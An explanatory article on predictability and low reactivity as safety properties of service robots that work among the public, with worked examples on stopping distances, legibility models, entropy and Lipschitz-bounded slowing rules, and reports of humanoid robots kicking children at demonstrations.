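# Predictability and low reactivity as safety properties of service robots that meet the public

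## Service robots among the public and how they choose their actions

Predictability and low reactivity are two safety properties of robots that work near people. A robot is predictable to the extent that people around it can foresee what it will do next. A robot with low reactivity gives only a small, measured response to a push, a shout, a wave or a stranger's request, and reserves stronger, protective responses for signs of danger. Both properties matter most for public-facing service robots, which do non-industrial jobs in places where untrained members of the public can come near them.

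### Which robots, and where they work

Delivery robots carry food to restaurant tables and parcels along pavements. Cleaning robots scrub the floors of stations and shops, often while people are walking on them. Guide and reception robots greet visitors, answer questions and lead the way to a gate or an office. *Systematic analysis of requirements for socially acceptable service robots* (Ruo, Arreghini and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier projects of this kind, including TOOMAS, which approached shoppers and accompanied them to the product they wanted, and SPENCER, which guided passengers through large, crowded airports. Shop robots check shelves or serve at a counter. Humanoid robots dance at events and pose for photographs with the audience.

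The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, publishes the most widely used sales count. Its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts worldwide shipments of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025. Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics. Hospitality robots, mostly for mobile guidance, information and telepresence, were the second-largest group, and cleaning robots were the third. Sales of full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) were about 7,000.

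The total covers only the 238 suppliers in the federation's sample, so the true number is probably higher, but many of these robots never meet the public. The federation's release of the year before, *service robots see global growth boom*, described the main transport use as indoor work away from public traffic. The federation's counts of over 42,000 hospitality robots and 25,000 cleaning robots sold in 2024 are a better guide to how many new robots work among shoppers and travellers. The sample changes from year to year, and the federation warns against comparing reports, so a growth rate calculated from the two releases would be unreliable.

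### The people nearby

A factory can put a robot behind a fence or admit only staff who know how it moves. Similarly, in a working draft of *Robotics — Safety requirements* from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), an industrial environment is a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access, while service robots may meet people of any age or ability.

Much existing safety practice is poorly suited to robots that meet the public. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, evaluated three robots over three years: one that cleaned a park, one that cleaned a pedestrian underpass and one that helped visitors in a public library. Most of the safety standards available to them came from industry. These standards assume healthy, working-age adults who have been introduced to the risks of their workplace, and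 they consider harm to individuals but not to groups. Public spaces also contain children and older people, who may not know what the robot can do to them and may be unable to get out of its way. The project's safety experts therefore had to adapt industrial test procedures before using them.

People in a public space have not agreed to share it with a robot, as warehouse workers do when they take the job, and they often have no one to complain to. Van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues (2025) ran three workshops in Brussels with 40 civil servants, company staff and academics. In *Responsible Service Robots*, they point out that a robot which welcomes or guides people in a city centre may have no technical staff on the spot. Participants mentioned crowds and vandalism several times as practical difficulties.

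*I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), a study of people with visual impairments around mobile service robots, found that they worried mainly about safety and privacy and needed more information about a robot than other bystanders do to feel safe near it. A light that signals a turn, for example, does not help someone who cannot see it. The study also recommends that people with disabilities test autonomous robots before the robots go into public use.

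People can have three roles in relation to a service robot. The **operator**, for example a shopping centre or the firm that rents the robot to it, is responsible for the robot. The **user** is the person the robot serves. The **bystander** just happens to be near it. Some robots have bystanders but no apparent users. The two cleaning robots that Memmesheimer and colleagues evaluated served nobody in particular but still encountered passers-by, so the team scored them on the quality of interaction as well as on cleaning.

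In this illustrative example, a wheeled guide robot in a shopping centre is leading a visitor, its user, to a pharmacy. The robot weighs 60 kg, is chest-high to an adult and travels at up to 1 metre per second, a slow walk. On the way it meets three bystanders: an adult who hurries past looking at a phone, a child who runs across its path, and a teenager who pushes it while friends watch. The operator's nearest employee is in an office two floors up.

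### The layers that produce an action

Several systems, stacked in layers and running at different speeds, decide what the guide robot does in each of these encounters.

The lowest layer is the motor controller. It receives a target, such as a wheel speed, and adjusts the current to the motors many times a second to hold it. On a robot with legs, this layer also keeps the machine upright. When a push tips the body, the controller shifts weight, swings an arm or puts out a foot within a fraction of a second, usually without taking into account whether someone is standing where the foot will land. A wheeled robot with a wide, heavy base needs much less balancing because its shape keeps it stable.

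The navigation planner sits above the motor controller. It uses a stored map to work out a route to the pharmacy, then revises the next few metres several times a second as people and trolleys move. A common method gives each candidate path a penalty that rises with its length and its closeness to obstacles, and selects the path with the lowest penalty. The planner then sends speeds and turns to the motor controller.

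The next layer up decides whom to greet, where to go, what to say and when to give up. A fixed script can do this, as can a remote human operator or a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text that composes its replies and can select actions. Ruo and colleagues' requirements for a receptionist robot illustrate the kind of rule this layer needs. The robot should find out where the visitor wants to go, choose a route, accompany the visitor, and warn the visitor if they stray from it. It should start a conversation only with people who move towards it and stop in front of it, so that it leaves passers-by alone. This rule separates users from bystanders fairly well, but the robot would also start a conversation with the teenager, who walks up and stops just as a customer would.

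The fourth part, which engineers call a safety function, is separate from the other three and can override them. Memmesheimer and colleagues describe a safety function as running from a sensor, through processing logic, to the switching or control of the machine's output. On the guide robot, it might be a laser scanner near the floor, wired so that anything inside a set distance slows or stops the wheels regardless of the planner's commands. Its designers keep it simple because they have to show how rarely it fails dangerously. Because such scanners must detect legs in dark clothing, one standard requires testing them with cylinders in black material that reflects only 1.8% of light, about as much as black corduroy trousers.

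A safety function can respond only to what its sensor detects. A scanner that sweeps a single horizontal plane at shin height will detect a running child's legs but not a hand reaching over the top of the robot.

Not every robot keeps its layers apart. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, report that for general-purpose robots a single learned model is becoming the dominant design, in place of separate modules for perception, planning and control. Such a vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction in words, and puts out movements. They write it as a conditional probability:

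π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, l)

Here aₜ is the action at time t, o₁ to oₜ are all the observations up to that time, and l is the instruction. The model assigns probabilities to possible actions, and nobody has written a rule that links the teenager's push to the robot's next movement. Some of these models predict a sequence of actions from one observation, which makes motion smoother because the model replans less often. This is a disadvantage near people. If a sequence lasts one second and the child runs in a tenth of a second after the camera image, the model has computed the remaining nine tenths of the movement without taking the child into account, so some other part of the robot has to interrupt it.

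Li and colleagues stress that this interruption has to be quick, because a correct decision can become useless if a check delays it. This favours a simple safety function outside the learned model over a second, slower model that monitors the first.

### Where surprises come from

Each layer can surprise a bystander in its own way. The motor controller does so through sudden movement. When van der Schoor and colleagues demonstrated prototypes in the Brussels workshops, participants perceived quick movements as unpredictable and came to mistrust the robots. The workshops involved 40 people, most of them civil servants or company staff, and no measurements support the observation. It does suggest that speed alone can make a robot seem erratic, even if its route is regular.

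The planner behaves unexpectedly when it rates two paths almost equally. If passing the hurrying adult on the left scores almost the same as passing on the right, a shift of a few centimetres in the adult's position can flip the planner's choice, and the robot swerves to the other side just as the adult does.

In the task layer, surprises concern what the robot is trying to do. It may abandon its user to greet someone else, say something out of place, or set off for a different shop because a stranger told it to. Even the safety function can startle people, by stopping the robot abruptly in front of someone walking close behind. People may also be surprised when a remote human takes over from the planner in the middle of a corridor, because the robot's behavior changes and there may be no visible sign of the switch.

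Remote control also makes footage of incidents hard to interpret. The International Federation of Robotics notes that most current uses of humanoids are still specialised and often need a human to control the robot remotely. Memmesheimer and colleagues cite field work in which hidden human controllers steered and repaired research robots in a public plaza. A twenty-second clip of a humanoid lunging towards the front row at a festival would look much the same whatever the cause. A remote operator may have misjudged the distance, or the balance controller may have taken a recovery step after someone off camera shoved the robot. The lunge could also be a scripted dance move with the audience standing too close, or the output of a learned model.

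The remedy depends on what caused the movement. Better training can address a remote operator's mistakes and a gentler balance controller can address a dangerous recovery step, but neither will fix a bad script. Identifying the cause requires a timestamped log from the robot of who or what was in control, what command each layer issued and what the sensors registered. Without that log, a video clip may be good evidence that a robot moved dangerously near people, but it is poor evidence of how the robot's autonomous behaviour responds to them.

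### Hazard, risk and protective response

A **hazard** is anything that could cause harm. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) lists several that the ISO standard for personal care robots covers, and three of them closely fit the guide robot. The first is its motion, since it weighs 60 kg and moves at walking pace. The second is a wrong autonomous decision, such as choosing a route through a gap too narrow for both the robot and a pram. The third is people's lack of awareness of the robot, as with the adult on the phone. The teenager creates a fourth hazard, because a push could topple the robot onto somebody. A draft revision of the standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), lists instability in a collision under its own heading.

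The **risk** from a hazard combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. According to Memmesheimer and colleagues, safety engineers decide how reliable a safety function must be by considering the severity of the injury, how long a person is exposed to the hazard, and the person's chance of avoiding the harm. The same robot therefore poses different risks to different people. The hurrying adult is near it for two seconds, can sidestep once he looks up, and would probably only be bruised. The child is exposed just as briefly, but is smaller, may fall, and cannot judge where the robot is going. A shop assistant whose counter is beside the robot's usual route is exposed to it all day.

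The child is the hard case because the robot has to detect a running child from far away to stop in time. Suppose the robot needs 0.2 seconds to register an obstacle and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. From full speed it takes 1.2 seconds to stop and travels 0.7 metres. A child running straight at it at 3 metres per second covers 3.6 metres in that time. The robot therefore has to detect the child from 4.3 metres away to stop before they meet, and in a crowd it may not have a clear view that far. At half speed the robot stops in 0.7 seconds and the required distance falls to about 2.3 metres. Slowing down where children may appear thus provides much of the safety that would otherwise require a better sensor.

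A **protective response** is a fixed action that lowers danger, such as slowing, stopping or settling into a stable posture. The guide robot brakes for the running child. It would do better to slow down and keep its course for the hurrying adult, because an abrupt halt could put it in his path. After the teenager's push, it can lock its wheels until it is steady. These actions are easy to specify for a robot on a broad wheeled base, which is stable when it does nothing. Cutting the power is the obvious emergency stop for such a robot, but a humanoid that has to balance will fall if its motors lose power, endangering anyone beside it. Its protective response has to be a movement into a controlled crouch or a wide stance, and the balance controller has to keep working until the robot reaches that position.

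## What it means for a robot to be predictable

Calling a robot predictable means little unless we state who is predicting, how far ahead and in how much detail. A shop assistant who has watched a guide robot turn left at the fountain every day for a month can guess its next move better than a hurrying adult who has seen it for two seconds, or a running child who may never have seen a robot before.

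### Observer, time horizon and level of detail

A robot is **predictable** to the extent that its behaviour matches what an observer forecasts. Predictability is defined for a particular observer, period and level of detail. If the observer knows where the robot is going, they forecast its path, and predictability is how closely the robot follows that path.

How far ahead an observer needs to predict a robot's movement depends on what they have to do with the prediction. Suppose an adult needs one second to notice the guide robot and another to step aside. At 1 metre per second, the robot covers 2 metres in that time, so the adult has to foresee its next 2 metres. Almost anyone can predict the next tenth of a second, because a 60 kg machine cannot change course much in that time, but this is too short for anyone to act on the prediction. A parent deciding where to leave a pram needs to predict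 where the robot will go over several minutes, but much less precisely.

Most bystanders also need to know only which side the robot will pass on, how close it will come and whether it will stop. Schulz, Holthaus and colleagues (2019), in *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving*, tested a much finer detail, how a robot speeds up and slows down. In a house set up for research, 38 people put cups into the basket of a wheeled robot. On some trips its speed changed at a steady rate, and on others it eased in and out of motion as cartoon characters do. Average ratings of perceived safety were 3.93 and 3.98 out of 5, and the difference was not statistically significant. Feeling safe near a robot is different from predicting it correctly, but the result suggests that exactly how a robot speeds up and slows down matters little to the people nearby.

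### Four similar properties

In everyday speech, predictability overlaps with legibility, repeatability, reliability and explainability. But a robot can have any one of the five without the others, as these invented examples show.

| Property | Meaning | A robot with this property alone |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | An observer can foresee what the robot will do. | A floor scrubber wanders at random inside a taped-off area. Shoppers can foresee that it will stay inside the tape, but not which corner it is heading for. It never repeats a route, often misses patches and keeps no record of its choices. |
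| Legibility | An observer can tell the robot's goal early from its motion. | A guide robot swings out towards the right door at once, on a curve that nobody expects and that changes from trip to trip. It often breaks down on the way, and its engineers cannot account for the curves. |
| Repeatability | The robot does the same thing in the same situation. | A robot swerves whenever a certain pattern of shadow falls on the floor, and loses its visitor each time. Nobody has noticed the pattern, and the swerve gives no clue to where the robot is going. |
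| Reliability | The robot seldom fails at its job. | A delivery robot arrives on time on 999 trips out of 1,000. A learned planner picks a different winding route each time, for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. |
| Explainability | People can find out why the robot acted as it did. | A robot's log shows that it turned because a random number fell below 0.3. Nobody could have foreseen the turn, which took the visitor to the wrong shop. |

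Measuring a robot's predictability requires an observer, unlike measuring its repeatability, which concerns the robot alone and can be done in an empty room. Explanations of a robot's behavior tend to come too late to protect anyone, because investigators read the log after the accident.

### A model of expected paths and legible goals

Predictability and legibility are the hardest pair to tell apart. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) argues that the two differ fundamentally and often conflict, whereas roboticists had often treated legible motion as a by-product of predictable motion. Motion is predictable if it follows the path that an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who has seen only part of the path can work out the goal. Similarly, the handwriting in a person's diary may look just as their friends would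 expect and still be hard to read.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the model in full. It rests on a finding from psychology that people expect others, including robots, to reach their goals efficiently. The observer is assumed to have a cost function C, which gives a higher number to a less efficient path. The predictability of a path ξ is then

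Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

The lowest-cost path scores highest, and the score falls exponentially as the cost rises. C is the cost the observer expects the robot to minimise, which may differ from the cost its planner minimises. If the guide robot's planner adds a heavy penalty for passing close to shop windows, it may choose a route that is optimal under that penalty but looks like a pointless detour to the visitor behind it.

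For legibility, the model needs the probability that an observer gives to each possible goal after seeing the robot move from its start S to a point Q. Bayes' rule makes this proportional to the prior probability of the goal, P(G), multiplied by the probability of seeing that partial path if the robot were heading there. The second quantity is the share of all paths to the goal that begin in the observed way, with costly paths counting for exponentially less. Adding up every possible path is impractical, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate the sum by the cheapest one:

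P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C[S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to goal G, and V_G(S) is the lowest cost from the start. The formula compares the cost of reaching the goal via the observed path with the cost of going there directly. A goal becomes less likely when that path is a wasteful way to reach it.

Legibility is the probability of the true goal, G*, averaged over the whole movement:

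Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger at the beginning, so a path scores well if it reveals the goal early. A simple choice is T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. Most of the work behind these formulas concerned robot arms. *But where are you going* applies the same distinction to mobile robots that share space with people. Driving straight from A to B is predictable, but a robot may have to drive differently to show people that it is heading for B and not C.

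### Two doors

In this example the robot starts at (0, 0), with distances in metres. Door A is at (−2, 6) and door B, the robot's real goal, is at (2, 6). The observer considers the doors equally likely goals and expects short paths, so the cost is path length.

On the direct path, the robot is at (1, 3) when it is halfway to B. It has 3.16 metres left to B and would have 4.24 metres left to A. Both doors are equally far from the start, and the distance already covered is the same whichever door the robot is heading for, so those terms cancel:

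P(B) = exp(−3.16) / (exp(−3.16) + exp(−4.24)) ≈ 0.75

Now suppose the robot drives first to (2, 3) and then straight ahead to B. At the bend it has 3 metres left to B and would have 5 left to A:

P(B) = exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−5)) ≈ 0.88

The bent path is 6.61 metres long and the direct one 6.32, a difference of about 4%. The bent path's predictability score is exp(−0.28), or about 0.76, times that of the direct path. The bend helps an observer who does not know the goal, and it helps early. When the robot has advanced 1.5 metres towards the wall with the doors, this observer gives B a probability of 0.69 on the bent path and 0.60 on the direct one. An observer who already knows the goal sees the robot take an odd route.

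These numbers depend on the unit of length. If we measure the same paths in centimetres, the formula makes the observer almost certain of B at the halfway point of the direct path, and the bent path's predictability falls to less than a trillionth of the direct path's. The unit sets how strictly the observer expects efficiency, and that strictness has to be estimated by studying real observers.

The model also fails for extreme paths. If the robot went to B by way of (10, 3), the observer would, under the model, be 98% sure of B at the bend, although the trip would be three times as long as necessary. A real person would probably conclude that the robot was broken or going somewhere else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient a path can be and look for the most legible path within that limit, which they call a trust region.

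In their examples, the most legible path may also pass closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because the robot exaggerates its movement away from the wrong goal. If a person is standing there, making the goal clearer could make the movement more dangerous.

### How people judged the motion

To test the model, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each watched videos in which a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human whose head was out of the frame reached for one of two objects close together. For each of the three, the researchers prepared one path with a higher predictability score and another with a higher legibility score.

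Participants who knew the goal drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated on a seven-point scale how well it matched their drawing. The others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

On average, the first set rated the predictable path 0.8 points closer to what they had expected. In the second set, a score that combined speed and correctness averaged 6.75 for the legible path and 5.73 for the predictable one. Random guessing would score 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant but small, since the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in each measure.

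The averages hide a failure with HERB, whose supposedly predictable path people found no more expected than its legible one. Dragan and Srinivasa count the human reach as a success, but the p-value they print, 0.28, would not be significant and may be a misprint for 0.028. The one clear success for predictability is therefore the moving dot, the character least like a real robot.

The researchers then asked five people without technical training how they expected HERB to reach, and got five different answers. One thought the robot's hand was too big and would knock over the other object, another thought it would move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The formula may well be right for each person, but each would need a different C. A robot in a shopping centre meets thousands of strangers and has no chance to learn what each one expects.

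People can instead learn what to expect from the robot. In a separate study of familiarisation, Dragan and Srinivasa found that watching a robot move made people significantly better at predicting it, but the benefit depended on how natural the motion was. Familiarity would help the shop assistant more than a first-time visitor. It would also make an operator's own staff less reliable judges of whether the public can predict a robot.

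Another experiment, with 297 usable responses, used the moving dot to test the trust region. Letting the dot depart somewhat from the expected path made its goal clearer, but going beyond a middle setting made it no clearer. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw the middle setting, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

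Participants in all these experiments only had to watch a video, which the researchers had slowed down. The adult with the phone might glance at the robot only once.

### Predicting from a glance

Gopalakrishnan and Kambhampati (2020) argue in *Minimizing Robot Navigation-Graph For Position-Based Predictability By Humans* that a nurse or a waiter cannot be expected to track a robot's goal or remember where it came from. They say such a person therefore needs to be able to tell from the robot's current position alone where it might be in the next few steps. They call this **position-based predictability**.

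The robots in one study follow a network of one-way paths marked on the floor with tape. At most points the robot has only one way to go, but at a branching point, which has two or more exits, people have to guess which one it will take. One measure of predictability multiplies the number of branching points on the robot's routes by the total number of exits at those points, giving more weight to more important tasks. On a single route, three junctions with two exits each score 3 × 6 = 18, and two junctions with three exits each score 2 × 6 = 12. The lower score is better because the robot reaches fewer points where people have to guess. A second measure divides the number of points on the routes by the number of branching points to give the average distance between branching points.

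Gopalakrishnan and Kambhampati tested the idea on 36 people recruited online. Each saw two small grids with two robots and a fixed path for a person to walk, and had to find the step at which the person and a robot would collide. One grid had 14 points, three of them branching points. The other had 16 points but only one branching point. After the researchers excluded seven people, mostly for guessing or taking extremely long, the average time was 87 seconds for the grid with three branching points and 38 seconds for the grid with one.

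The study compared only one pair of puzzles, and people don't spend 38 seconds working out how to get past a robot. Still, it shows that forks can add more mental work than extra floor space does, and measuring only the area a robot uses would miss this. The method suits robots with a fixed set of errands. A guide robot that has to go wherever a visitor asks would need many more junctions.

A third measure, **entropy**, applies to any kind of action, including speech. If the robot takes each possible next action a with probability p(a), the entropy of its next action is

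H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Entropy is measured in bits. A robot that is equally likely to pass on the left or the right has an entropy of 1 bit. If it passes on the right nine times out of ten, its entropy is 0.47 bits, and if it always passes on the right, its entropy is zero. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) gives the example of a simulated agent on a grid. The more the agent's tasks restricted its choice of paths, the lower its entropy was and the fewer observations an observer needed, on average, to predict its path.

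Engineers can compute entropy without recruiting human participants, and can train robots to lower it. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) uses the average entropy over an endless run, and defines an agent as predictable if standard inference algorithms can easily predict its next state from its past ones. A child who has just come round a corner hasn't seen those past states, and so may not be able to predict what a robot that meets this definition will do next.

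Surprise measures how unexpected an action is to a particular observer. It is defined as −log₂ q(a), where q(a) is the probability the observer gave to action a before it happened. Averaged over the robot's actions, surprise equals their entropy if the observer's probabilities are correct and exceeds it if they are wrong. A robot whose actions have zero entropy can therefore still surprise people who expect it to act differently.

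### Three hard cases

Two observers can differ widely in how well they predict the same robot, as a performance in China's Xinjiang region shows. On 1 June 2026, at an amusement park in the Urumqi botanical garden, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach. Mint's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public demo in China* describes a Unitree G1 performing a choreographed routine close to a crowd of children and parents. The robot punched the air, spun round and extended a leg into the boy. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026) reports that the park's manager was controlling the robot at the time, and that the boy's parent later said he was all right.

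According to the entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, nobody has established exactly why the kick happened. It may have come from a stored move that ran as planned, a command sent at the wrong moment or a spin that carried the robot too far.

Suppose the kick was a stored move and the manager knew it was coming. For the manager, the robot's next action then had zero entropy and the kick carried zero surprise. If the boy had given a kick at that moment a probability of 1%, his surprise was 6.6 bits. The robot was perfectly predictable to the manager but almost completely unpredictable to the boy, the only one of the two within reach of its foot.

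The manager's knowledge could have protected the boy only if the manager had moved the children back or delayed the kick. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a Chinese news magazine article, reports that there was no solid barrier in Urumqi. It also quotes an operations manager at another amusement park, where staff have to clear the crowd before a robot makes any large movement. In an earlier case it covers, a robot's kick at a science museum in Xiangyang cost a five-year-old girl four teeth, and the museum blamed an operator for misjudging the safe distance. A fence would have protected both children even if nobody had predicted the kicks.

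A robot run by a deterministic neural network always produces the same output for the same input, so an engineer with a copy of the network and the robot's exact sensor readings could compute its next action with certainty. But the robot's camera never records exactly the same image twice, and a slight change in the light may be enough to make the robot pass on the right instead of the left. To a bystander in a shopping centre, who sees neither the camera image nor the calculation, the two may look equally likely. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* proves that deterministic policies can achieve the lowest possible value of its measure, so a robot could score well on it and still baffle the people around it.

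The last case is a robot that lunges at everyone who comes within 2 metres. Within a week, all the regulars know this. The robot is repeatable, its next action has an entropy of zero, and a regular can forecast the lunge well in advance. It is also dangerous. Its predictability helps a little, because adults who know about the lunge can keep away. But newcomers find out only when it lunges at them, and a wheelchair user in a narrow corridor may be unable to get around it.

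### What predictability leaves out of safety

Predictability mainly affects a person's chance of avoiding harm, which is one part of risk. It can also reduce exposure if people use their forecasts to stay away, but it has no effect on severity. At full speed the 60 kg guide robot carries 30 joules of kinetic energy, whether or not the person it hits expected it. Halving its speed cuts that to 7.5 joules, which also helps people who don't notice the robot, such as the adult looking at his phone.

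To avoid a collision, a person has to notice the robot, understand what it is about to do, and have the time and room to move. A blind visitor may miss a robot's path that is obvious to others, and a person hemmed in by a crowd can foresee a collision but be unable to prevent it. A robot that relies on being predictable therefore depends partly on the public to avoid collisions, and this burden falls most heavily on the people least able to do so.

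Forecasts are also reliable only in situations like those they are based on. The shop assistant is confident because the robot drove past her counter for a month, but nobody interfered with it in that time, so she has never seen how it reacts when a teenager shoves it.

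## What it means for a robot to have low reactivity

A robot's **reactivity** is how much its behaviour changes in response to a given change in what it senses or is told. A robot that spins round when tapped on the shoulder is highly reactive to touch. One that slows slightly and carries on has low reactivity to touch, though it may still be highly reactive to a shout.

### Limiting the size of a response

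Reactivity is a ratio: the change in behaviour divided by the change in the stimulus. Mathematicians limit such ratios with a condition, Lipschitz continuity, which *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) applies to a robot's policy, the function that turns observations into actions. A policy f meets the condition if there is a constant L such that, for any two observations x₁ and x₂,

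‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L ‖x₁ − x₂‖

In words, two actions never differ by more than L times the difference between the observations that led to them. The smaller L is, the less the robot's behaviour can change when its observations change slightly.

Designers have to choose how to measure these differences. We measure a push in newtons and a shout in decibels, so a single L for the whole robot would mean little. Designers need a separate limit for each kind of stimulus. Differences in wording are the hardest to measure, because two requests that differ by one word can mean opposite things.

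A limit on the ratio doesn't rule out escalation. If L allows the robot to change speed by 0.1 metres per second after a 20-newton push, it also allows a change of 1 metre per second after a 200-newton push. Low reactivity therefore also requires that the robot's response not become more forceful as provocation grows stronger or more frequent. Forcefulness here covers speed towards people, the force of any contact, and loudness. The response can still become gentler. For example, the robot might carry on after one tap, slow down after a second and stop after a third.

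Loudness illustrates why the second condition matters. Suppose a robot always speaks 5 decibels above the noise around it. Its volume rises by only one decibel for each decibel of noise, but if some teenagers keep shouting 5 decibels louder than the robot to drown it out, the two sides take turns raising the volume from 60 decibels to 65, 70, 75 and beyond. A robot that stayed at its first volume would not drive this escalation.

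### How robotics uses the word

Roboticists usually consider reactivity desirable, and "low reactivity" is not a standard term in the field. The textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) defines reactiveness as the ability to deal quickly with drastic changes in the environment. In one example, an object slips out of a robot's gripper and the robot picks it up again. *A Holistic Approach to Reactive Mobile Manipulation* (Haviland, Sünderhauf and Corke, 2021) describes reactive systems as highly responsive and robust to change, but typically too simple for most real-world tasks.

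The word can also describe a robot's design. According to *SkiROS2* (2023), which presents a robot control platform, a reactive system connects input directly to output without an internal representation of the world. A deliberative system plans first and ignores new observations while it carries out the plan. Most modern robots combine the two. An engineer who made the guide robot less reactive in this sense might remove the part that brakes for a running child.

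Smoothness, robustness and compliance are the nearest established terms. Smooth behaviour has no abrupt changes. To obtain it, *DAMP* (2026) trains a humanoid's walking policy with a penalty on the average squared sensitivity of its action probabilities to its state:

penalty = E[ ‖∇ₛ log π(a | s)‖² ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ₛ measures how fast its logarithm changes as the state changes. Because this is an average over situations that arose in training, it encourages smoothness but doesn't guarantee it. A shove unlike any in the training data could still make the robot move violently.

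Robustness to disturbance means the robot keeps doing its job when something interferes. A humanoid that flings out an arm to stay upright may be very robust, but the arm could hit someone. Compliance is how readily a robot's body gives way to force. A compliant arm moves far when someone pushes it but pushes back weakly, so its reactivity is high if we measure position and low if we measure force. Force usually matters more to a person in contact with the arm.

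### Three rules for slowing down

A simple example shows how much reactivity depends on the way designers write a rule. Suppose the guide robot measures the distance d to the nearest person with an error of up to 0.1 metres. Under a gradual rule, it travels at 1.0 metre per second when the person is at least 2.0 metres away and stands still when the person is within 0.5 metres. Between those distances, its speed is

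v = (d − 0.5) / 1.5

The speed changes by 0.67 metres per second for each metre of distance, so an error of 0.1 metres changes it by only about 0.07 metres per second.

*CMR* (2026), on humanoids walking over rough ground, uses the same reasoning in a proof. If a policy's slope is at most M and the sensor noise is at most δ, the noise alone changes the action by at most M × δ. But a slightly wrong action also puts the robot in a slightly wrong position, which affects its next action. If the robot's dynamics amplify these deviations, the bound in the proof grows exponentially with the number of steps. A low L at each moment therefore doesn't guarantee a small change over a whole movement. The guide robot's gradual rule is safer in this respect, because going slightly too fast brings the robot closer to a standing person, which makes it slow down.

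A simpler rule is to travel at full speed when the person is more than 1.0 metre away and stop otherwise. If somebody stands 1.0 metre away, the readings scatter between 0.9 and 1.1 metres, and the robot judders as the commanded speed flips between zero and full speed. No value of L can describe this rule, because even a millimetre's difference in the reading can change the command by 1 metre per second.

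Separate distances for stopping and restarting prevent the flipping. The robot stops when the reading falls to 0.8 metres, restarts when it reaches 1.2 metres, and in between keeps doing what it was doing. Engineers call this hysteresis. Allowing for the 0.1-metre error in the reading, a person is at most 0.9 metres away when the robot stops and at least 1.1 metres away when it restarts, so the error alone can't make it switch back and forth.

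| Rule | Speed at a reading of 0.9 m | Speed at a reading of 1.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual slowing | 0.27 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| One stopping distance | 0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| Separate stop and restart distances | Unchanged: 0 or 1.0 m/s | Unchanged: 0 or 1.0 m/s |

Hysteresis makes the jumps less frequent but not smaller, and it makes the robot somewhat less predictable. At 1.0 metre the robot may be moving or standing still, depending on what happened earlier, so a bystander who has just come round the corner can't know which to expect.

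### Responding quickly to danger

The gradual rule works well for a person who stands still. As the robot approaches at full speed, the rule makes it brake at 0.67 metres per second squared, within the 1 metre per second squared that its brakes can manage. But if a child runs at the robot at 3 metres per second, the gap closes at 4 metres per second and the rule would require braking at 2.7 metres per second squared. The rule would also start slowing the robot only when the child was 2 metres away, but the robot has to detect the child from 4.3 metres away to stop before they meet.

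Low reactivity therefore means responding quickly and protectively to signs of danger, and responding little to anything else. A single limit on L can't achieve both. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) explains that no single constant is best for every situation, and that imposing one can keep a policy from reaching the best solution. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* points out that earlier work on humanoids mainly used such limits to reduce oscillations, and typically applied the same limit to every kind of input. The guide robot needs a strict limit for waves and shouts and a much looser one for a rapidly shrinking distance.

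The asymmetry exists because some mistakes do more harm than others. If the robot brakes for a child who was going to turn aside anyway, its user loses a few seconds, but if it fails to brake for one who keeps running, the child may be badly hurt. It makes sense to accept many false alarms to avoid one such collision, as long as the response to a false alarm is harmless.

A protective response is also a fixed action, so people can't provoke a stronger one by escalating their behavior. A teenager who jumps in front of the robot can make it stop, but jumping more wildly won't make it do anything else. A shove may be a provocation, but it could also topple the robot, so the robot should steady itself using only as much force as it needs to stay upright.

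*A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism* (2016) describes robot software with a similar priority. When the robot falls, one layer interrupts everything else and puts the robot into a posture that limits damage. Once the robot is back on its feet, the same layer restores the activity with the child. A separate layer responds to the child's social behaviour and adds small movements that make the robot seem alive.

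A robot with low reactivity can still make large, conspicuous movements to protect people. In September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid for factories and warehouses that can avoid people, stop or sit down. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes it dropping to its knees in a promotional video when a person comes round a corner. Sitting down makes it less likely to fall on anyone, so the movement is compatible with low reactivity as long as ordinary waves and shouts don't set it off.

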